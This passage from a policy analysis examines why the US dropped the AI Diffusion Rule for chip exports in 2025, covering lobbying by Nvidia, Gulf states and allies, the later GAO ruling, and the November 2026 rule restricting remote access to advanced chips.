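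The administration also reversed its H20 decision, agreeing in July to let sales resume (Kurtenbach, 2025, *Nvidia gets $5.5 billion carve-out from Trump to sell AI chips*). Sacks defended the change by arguing that American sales would take business from Huawei, which was also the companies' main argument against the Diffusion Rule. The New York Times reported that Huang had made his case to Trump in the Oval Office shortly before the change, with Sacks's support, and that Trump had agreed by the end of the meeting. In August the administration allowed Nvidia and its competitor AMD to sell AI chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue.

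Nvidia's loss in April therefore does not show that it lacked influence. The evidence of its influence is more direct for the H20, where a reported conversation ended in a decision. Coverage of the Diffusion Rule describes only complaints, meetings of unknown content and an outcome that Nvidia liked. Even the H20 reversal may have had more than one cause, since Lutnick linked it to trade talks in which China had agreed to supply rare-earth magnets.

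### What officials already believed

Vance told the AI summit in Paris in February that the future of AI would be won by building and not by "hand-wringing about safety", as quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations. Trump had already revoked Biden's AI order before most companies could have lobbied his new appointees. Given these views, the administration would have been suspicious of a long Biden regulation without any prompting from Nvidia. Kessler also took a partisan tone in his May statement, in which he rejected Biden's attempt to impose "ill-conceived and counterproductive AI policies on the American people".

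The dates do not prove that officials reached their view of the rule independently of industry. Oracle and Nvidia had attacked it before Trump took office, and on the day of its release Axios (2025) reported that companies saw a chance to change it through the incoming administration. Kessler voiced his concerns six weeks later. Lutnick's remarks about DeepSeek suggested, if anything, support for stricter control of Nvidia's chips. Republicans generally preferred light regulation, but they also wanted to keep advanced technology from China, so that preference alone did not determine their position on the rule. Sacks made his best-known attacks on the rule in May, after the decision was public.

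The administration's views are also hard to separate from the industry's. Maccioni and colleagues noted that the administration's technology backers generally wanted minimal regulation of AI, and Sacks himself came from the technology industry. Appointments had brought some of the industry's views into government without any need for lobbying.

The wish to use chips in trade negotiations looks much more like the administration's own idea. Nvidia and Oracle wanted to sell freely, and Microsoft wanted customers to be able to count on future supply, but separate agreements might give them neither. Bloomberg Law warned that companies could have to follow dozens of different policies. But the tiers were a poor fit for a government that wanted to bargain, because they gave 18 partners almost unlimited access in exchange for nothing new and offered everyone else terms that Washington had already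 published.

### Gulf governments and allies

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were "lobbying hard" for looser restrictions before the deadline, according to Axios' *Trump to scrap Biden's "AI diffusion rule" Thursday in win for chipmakers*. Emirati officials had discussed AI and chips at the White House in March. Their government pledged to invest up to $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, which Bloomberg Law said "bent the conversation" in its favour. A person familiar with the Emirates' AI plans told Combs that American officials had already been describing options to the Emiratis like those in the April reports, though without specifics. This is better evidence of influence than any of Huang's known meetings before May, because it connects a government's requests with the policy under discussion.

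The deals that followed were too large for the rule's ordinary limits. The UAE made a preliminary commitment to buy 500,000 Nvidia chips a year through 2027, as Bean, in *Trump's Reversal on AI Diffusion Controls Raises New Questions*, describes. The country cap would have allowed about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s over three years. If the UAE bought B200s, a single year's purchases would be nearly 23 times the cap:

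500,000 ÷ 22,000 ≈ 22.7

An approved Emirati company could have had more, about 141,000 B200s by 2027, but that is less than four months' worth of the planned purchases. American cloud companies with universal approval could have added chips of their own within their 7 percent limits. The administration would still have found it very difficult to both keep the caps and make this deal.

The administration could have accommodated the Gulf states without dropping the whole rule, by moving them to another tier or writing an exception for governments that signed agreements. Dropping it did not in itself bring large shipments to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, because both had needed licences since 2023. Gulf lobbying helps to explain why officials preferred separate deals, but not why they also lifted the caps on Poland and India.

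CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought diplomatic concerns had played an important role, noting that news of chip talks with Saudi Arabia and the UAE came out on the day of the BIS announcement. Trump was in the region from 13 to 16 May. But the timing is weaker evidence of a diplomatic motive than it looks, because the Biden administration had in effect set the 15 May deadline in January, and officials had to do something that week regardless of Trump's trip.

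House Democrats later requested an audit of the decision to sell chips to the UAE. They cited a New York Times investigation into that deal and the cryptocurrency money that had gone to Trump's team. The allegation concerns the chip sales, not the decision to drop the rule.

Allied governments had complained too. The European Commission expressed concern on the day BIS announced the rule, because it restricted some EU members and not others. India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland were among the countries facing caps. India had particular reason to object because its prime minister and Trump had agreed in February on a plan to speed up the building of AI data centres, which Bean considers "totally incongruent" with the rule. BIS cited damage to relations with such countries as a reason for dropping the rule. But Trump had announced tariffs on nearly all of them in April, so he was evidently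 willing to offend allies when he saw something to gain. Their complaints probably counted for more where they matched what his officials already wanted.

### Faults that others saw

In their letter, reproduced by Senator Roger Wicker's office in *Wicker, Colleagues Send Letter Calling for Reform to Biden AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the seven Republican senators called the rule difficult for companies to comply with and "even harder for the Federal government to enforce". They objected to Israel being in Tier 2 and predicted that buyers would turn to cheap Chinese substitutes. Although they had no chips to sell, that prediction was also the companies' central argument, so the senators are not entirely independent witnesses. They also made an important error, writing that only Tier 1 countries would have access to American technology.

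Think tanks found similar faults. Bean called the rule too broad, too rigid and hard to enforce, and criticized the lack of consultation. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington institute that favours a hard line on China, said in *Trump Administration Discards Proposed Framework for Preventing Diversion of AI Tech* (2025) that the rule's rigidity would have held back allies' AI industries. But FDD also thought the controls would probably have made significant progress in keeping leading AI technology from China, and that dropping them would let China exploit existing gaps.

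Republicans did not all agree either. Early in the year, Josh Hawley and Warren had asked the incoming leadership of Commerce to strengthen the rule, in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee. By July even Warren agreed with critics that the rule was complicated and burdensome. She and the Republican Mike Rounds still asked the administration to keep the incentives to build in the United States and the security requirements for data centres abroad, according to The Hill's *Bipartisan senators push for Trump to keep portions of Biden-era AI rule*.

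These criticisms explain why the rule had few defenders, but most critics wanted a better rule, and the administration dropped this one before writing another. The rule's complexity is also an odd reason to prefer separate agreements. Some experts told Freifeld that removing the tiers would make the system more complicated, and Bean doubted that Commerce had enough staff to negotiate and enforce several agreements at once. If one set of caps for roughly 120 countries was "unenforceable", a different agreement with each country would not obviously be easier to enforce.

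## What followed, and the formal repeal of November 2026

In May 2025 BIS promised a regulation repealing the AI Diffusion Rule and, at some later time, a replacement. The rule remained law for the next 18 months, though the government had said it would not enforce it. The repeal took effect on 19 November 2026, in a document that also introduced new controls on chips going to four Southeast Asian countries, Brazil, and data centres with large Chinese customers.

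### A law that nobody enforced

In November 2025, Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to look into this arrangement. She wanted to know whether the May press release was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires agencies to send each new rule to Congress and the head of GAO before it takes effect, and gives Congress a fast procedure for overturning it.

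Commerce replied that the press release had only announced the start of a process and explained how officials would use their discretion. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision of 12 May, agreed that the planned repeal was not yet final, since Commerce had taken none of the steps needed to complete it. But GAO found that the decision not to enforce the rule was final, because BIS had suspended the requirements for every company at once and had named no later step at which it might reconsider. Commerce had also written that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which made the policy hard to present as an internal matter. GAO concluded that Commerce had to submit the press release to Congress before the policy could take effect.

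The decision changed little in practice because GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*). But it confirmed that exporters' legal protection was weak. A company that sent a large shipment to Poland without a licence was breaking a regulation in force and relying on a press release that officials could withdraw. The law firm Pillsbury said companies had to make "risk-based decisions for compliance".

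A draft replacement described in March 2026 would have required government approval for large orders, even from allies. According to Rosenbaum and Levitt, BIS had issued no replacement by 5 June. The November rule dropped the worldwide licence requirement.

### Did Chinese-owned firms abroad still need a licence?

The delay also created doubt about an older control that the administration wanted to keep. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, wherever the buyer was.

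According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, in January 2025 BIS moved the licence requirement for the most powerful chips from its original section into the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, but left the requirement for a weaker class of chips where it was. Four months later, BIS said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and lawyers had to ask whether the older requirement for the most powerful chips still applied. If it didn't, a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia would have needed a licence for the weaker chips but not for the most powerful ones.

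BIS answered on 31 May 2026. It said that the requirement predated the Diffusion Rule and had continued to apply, and that non-enforcement covered only chips for companies without a parent in China or the other listed countries. The law firm Baker McKenzie gave a similar reading, saying that BIS had in effect returned to the old control by abandoning the new rule.

That is the sensible reading of what BIS intended, since nobody in the administration had proposed letting Chinese subsidiaries buy freely. But BIS based the requirement on a section of the Diffusion Rule, which it had told its officers not to enforce, rather than on the 2023 text. The difference matters to exporters because the 2023 control applied only if they knew about the buyer's Chinese parent, whereas under the newer section they could be liable without knowing.

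The guidance also allowed "bona fide operators" of data centres to keep using and servicing the chips they had, until further notice. Hogan Lovells took this to cover operators that might have received chips without a required licence. The allowance suggests that BIS thought some had, but it does not indicate how many chips were involved. It also does not show that the confusion caused the shipments, since smugglers and careless sellers were getting around the 2023 control before the Diffusion Rule.

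### What the November rule removed and kept

BIS released the new regulation on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on publication three days later (91 FR 74970). The summary in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is mostly about new restrictions and mentions the repeal last. BIS stated there that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced".

BIS removed most of the rule, including the worldwide licence requirement, the control on model weights and several licence exceptions. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investor newsletter by Gayed (2026), lists the exception for Tier 1 countries, the exception for small orders and the country caps among the provisions removed.

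BIS kept two parts of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). One is the licence exception for chips passing through private factories and warehouses. The other, more important part is BIS's authority over foreign-made advanced chips regardless of destination. Without it, BIS might have been unable to control a direct shipment of Nvidia processors from Taiwan to Brazil.

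It needed that authority for its new country controls. BIS restored the earlier licence requirements for China, the Gulf states and others, and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it said presented "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". In those five countries, chips going to companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if exporters file reports. Stan (2026) describes these reports as monthly in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

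| Case | AI Diffusion Rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Polish company buying 5,000 H100s | Licence, counted against the country cap | No licence based on the country |
| Malaysian company buying 500 H100s | No licence, only a certificate and notice | Licence |
| American cloud company expanding in Malaysia | At most 7 percent of its computing power, with universal approval | No licence and no ceiling, but regular reports |
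| Closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Licence to export the weights to many destinations | No specific control on weights |

The new system is much looser than the rule it replaced for most of the world, but stricter for a small buyer in Kuala Lumpur or São Paulo, because it drops the allowance of about 1,700 H100s a year. Gayed called the document "one of the largest deregulatory reversals in modern technology policy", while Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported it as a tightening. Both descriptions are partly right. Gayed compared the document with the text of the Diffusion Rule, which companies had never had to comply with. Compared with the rules they were following on 15 November, it mostly adds obligations.

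BIS also made it harder for chip factories and packaging companies to treat advanced chips as uncontrolled when the designer is based in a country for which a licence is now required. It warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence requirements.

### The control on rented computing power

BIS itself had helped make it possible for Chinese companies to rent American chips abroad. In 2009 it advised that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, as Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains.

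The new rule does not fully reverse that position but regulates the hardware instead. An exporter needs a licence for chips it knows will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. If a data centre takes on such customers after its chips have arrived, the change of use can require a licence. BIS reviews applications case by case.

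"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP. In H100s that is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,831 ≈ 758 chips

This is a low threshold. At 40 percent of peak speed, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform the 10²⁶ operations that the Diffusion Rule used to identify the most advanced models. They would draw about one megawatt, including servers and cooling, a tiny fraction of the capacity ByteDance was expected to lease in Malaysia. So the control covers almost any serious commercial rental, not only the clusters that could train a leading model.

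A customer might try to stay below the threshold by renting 700 chips in each of several places. BIS anticipated this by counting "linked" data centres together, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. Training one model across separate sites would probably link them in that sense, but running many small, unconnected jobs might not.

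A larger exception covers commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users. BIS said these did not pose the same threat. But the chips that rank videos can also train a language model, so the exception will work only if operators know what their customers are running and report it honestly.

Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thought that BIS had made "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of such earlier arrangements, and advised companies to consider raising their concerns in comments, which are due by 19 January. Like the Diffusion Rule, the new rule took effect before companies could formally comment. It gave them even less time to prepare, because the country licence requirement applied from the day of publication.

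### A BIS rule that BIS did not write

In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Stan, said they had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

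The statement came during an open dispute over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in Southeast Asia. American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said Commerce was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to the company, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). On the day of the rule's release, Trump acknowledged the tension and suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. Singapore confirmed it had investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations, and Malaysia said it was looking into whether companies had re-exported chips from its territory.

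Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal may have determined when the rule came out, but it probably doesn't explain most of its contents. The rule runs to 132 pages, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that officials were finishing a long-expected rule. The House had also passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The idea of restricting Malaysia and Thailand was at least 18 months old, since officials were already planning it when they dropped the Diffusion Rule.

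Huang soon regained favour. On the day the rule came out, Trump said Huang's return "isn't a bad idea" (Combs, 2026, *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule*). Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November, and Trump claimed credit (NPR, November 2026, *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia*).

### Later policy as evidence about May 2025

The companies that opposed the Diffusion Rule benefited from its formal repeal. The caps and tiers did not return in any form. American cloud companies can now expand in Malaysia without the 7 percent limit that had threatened Oracle and Microsoft there, while many of their local competitors must apply for licences. This is roughly what one would expect if industry pressure caused the rule's rescission in 2025.

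But one would expect much of it even without industry influence. Officials who disliked the tiers for their own reasons would not have brought them back either. The exemption also has a plausible security rationale, because Washington can supervise and punish an American company more easily than a little-known reseller. Biden's officials had favoured large American cloud providers for a similar reason, and not on Oracle's instructions.

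Other parts of the November rule went against commercial interests. Nvidia must now obtain licences for sales to local buyers in five countries, and it could lose orders from data centres that depend on Chinese customers. The exemption for American companies covers only the country requirement, so an American cloud provider that rents enough chips to a Chinese company is subject to the remote-access control. Oracle, one of the Diffusion Rule's early opponents, had lobbied Congress on remote access in June 2026, but the November rule still introduced the control.

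These restrictions do not prove that the companies lacked influence in 2025. They may have been able to defeat caps on Poland and India but not controls aimed at Chinese customers, which had strong support in Congress. Their influence may also have weakened by the time the Megaspeed affair made leniency towards Nvidia politically damaging. The decision-makers had changed as well. Lutnick's department announced the end of the Diffusion Rule, while the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule.

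Policy also did not move steadily in one direction between the two dates. In January 2026 BIS published terms in the Federal Register for licensing exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. The terms limited shipments of each product to half the volume sold to U.S. customers for domestic use, and required buyers to screen out unauthorized remote users. Taken alone, the January terms could suggest that Nvidia was getting its way, but the events of mid-November could suggest the opposite.

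The long delay is just as hard to interpret. The administration had promised a replacement and named Malaysia and Thailand as problems, yet its regulations left both largely unaddressed for 18 months. Lobbying could have caused the delay, but so could a staff shortage, disagreement between departments or the wish to protect trade talks with Beijing, which was Trump's own explanation for Lutnick's caution over Megaspeed.
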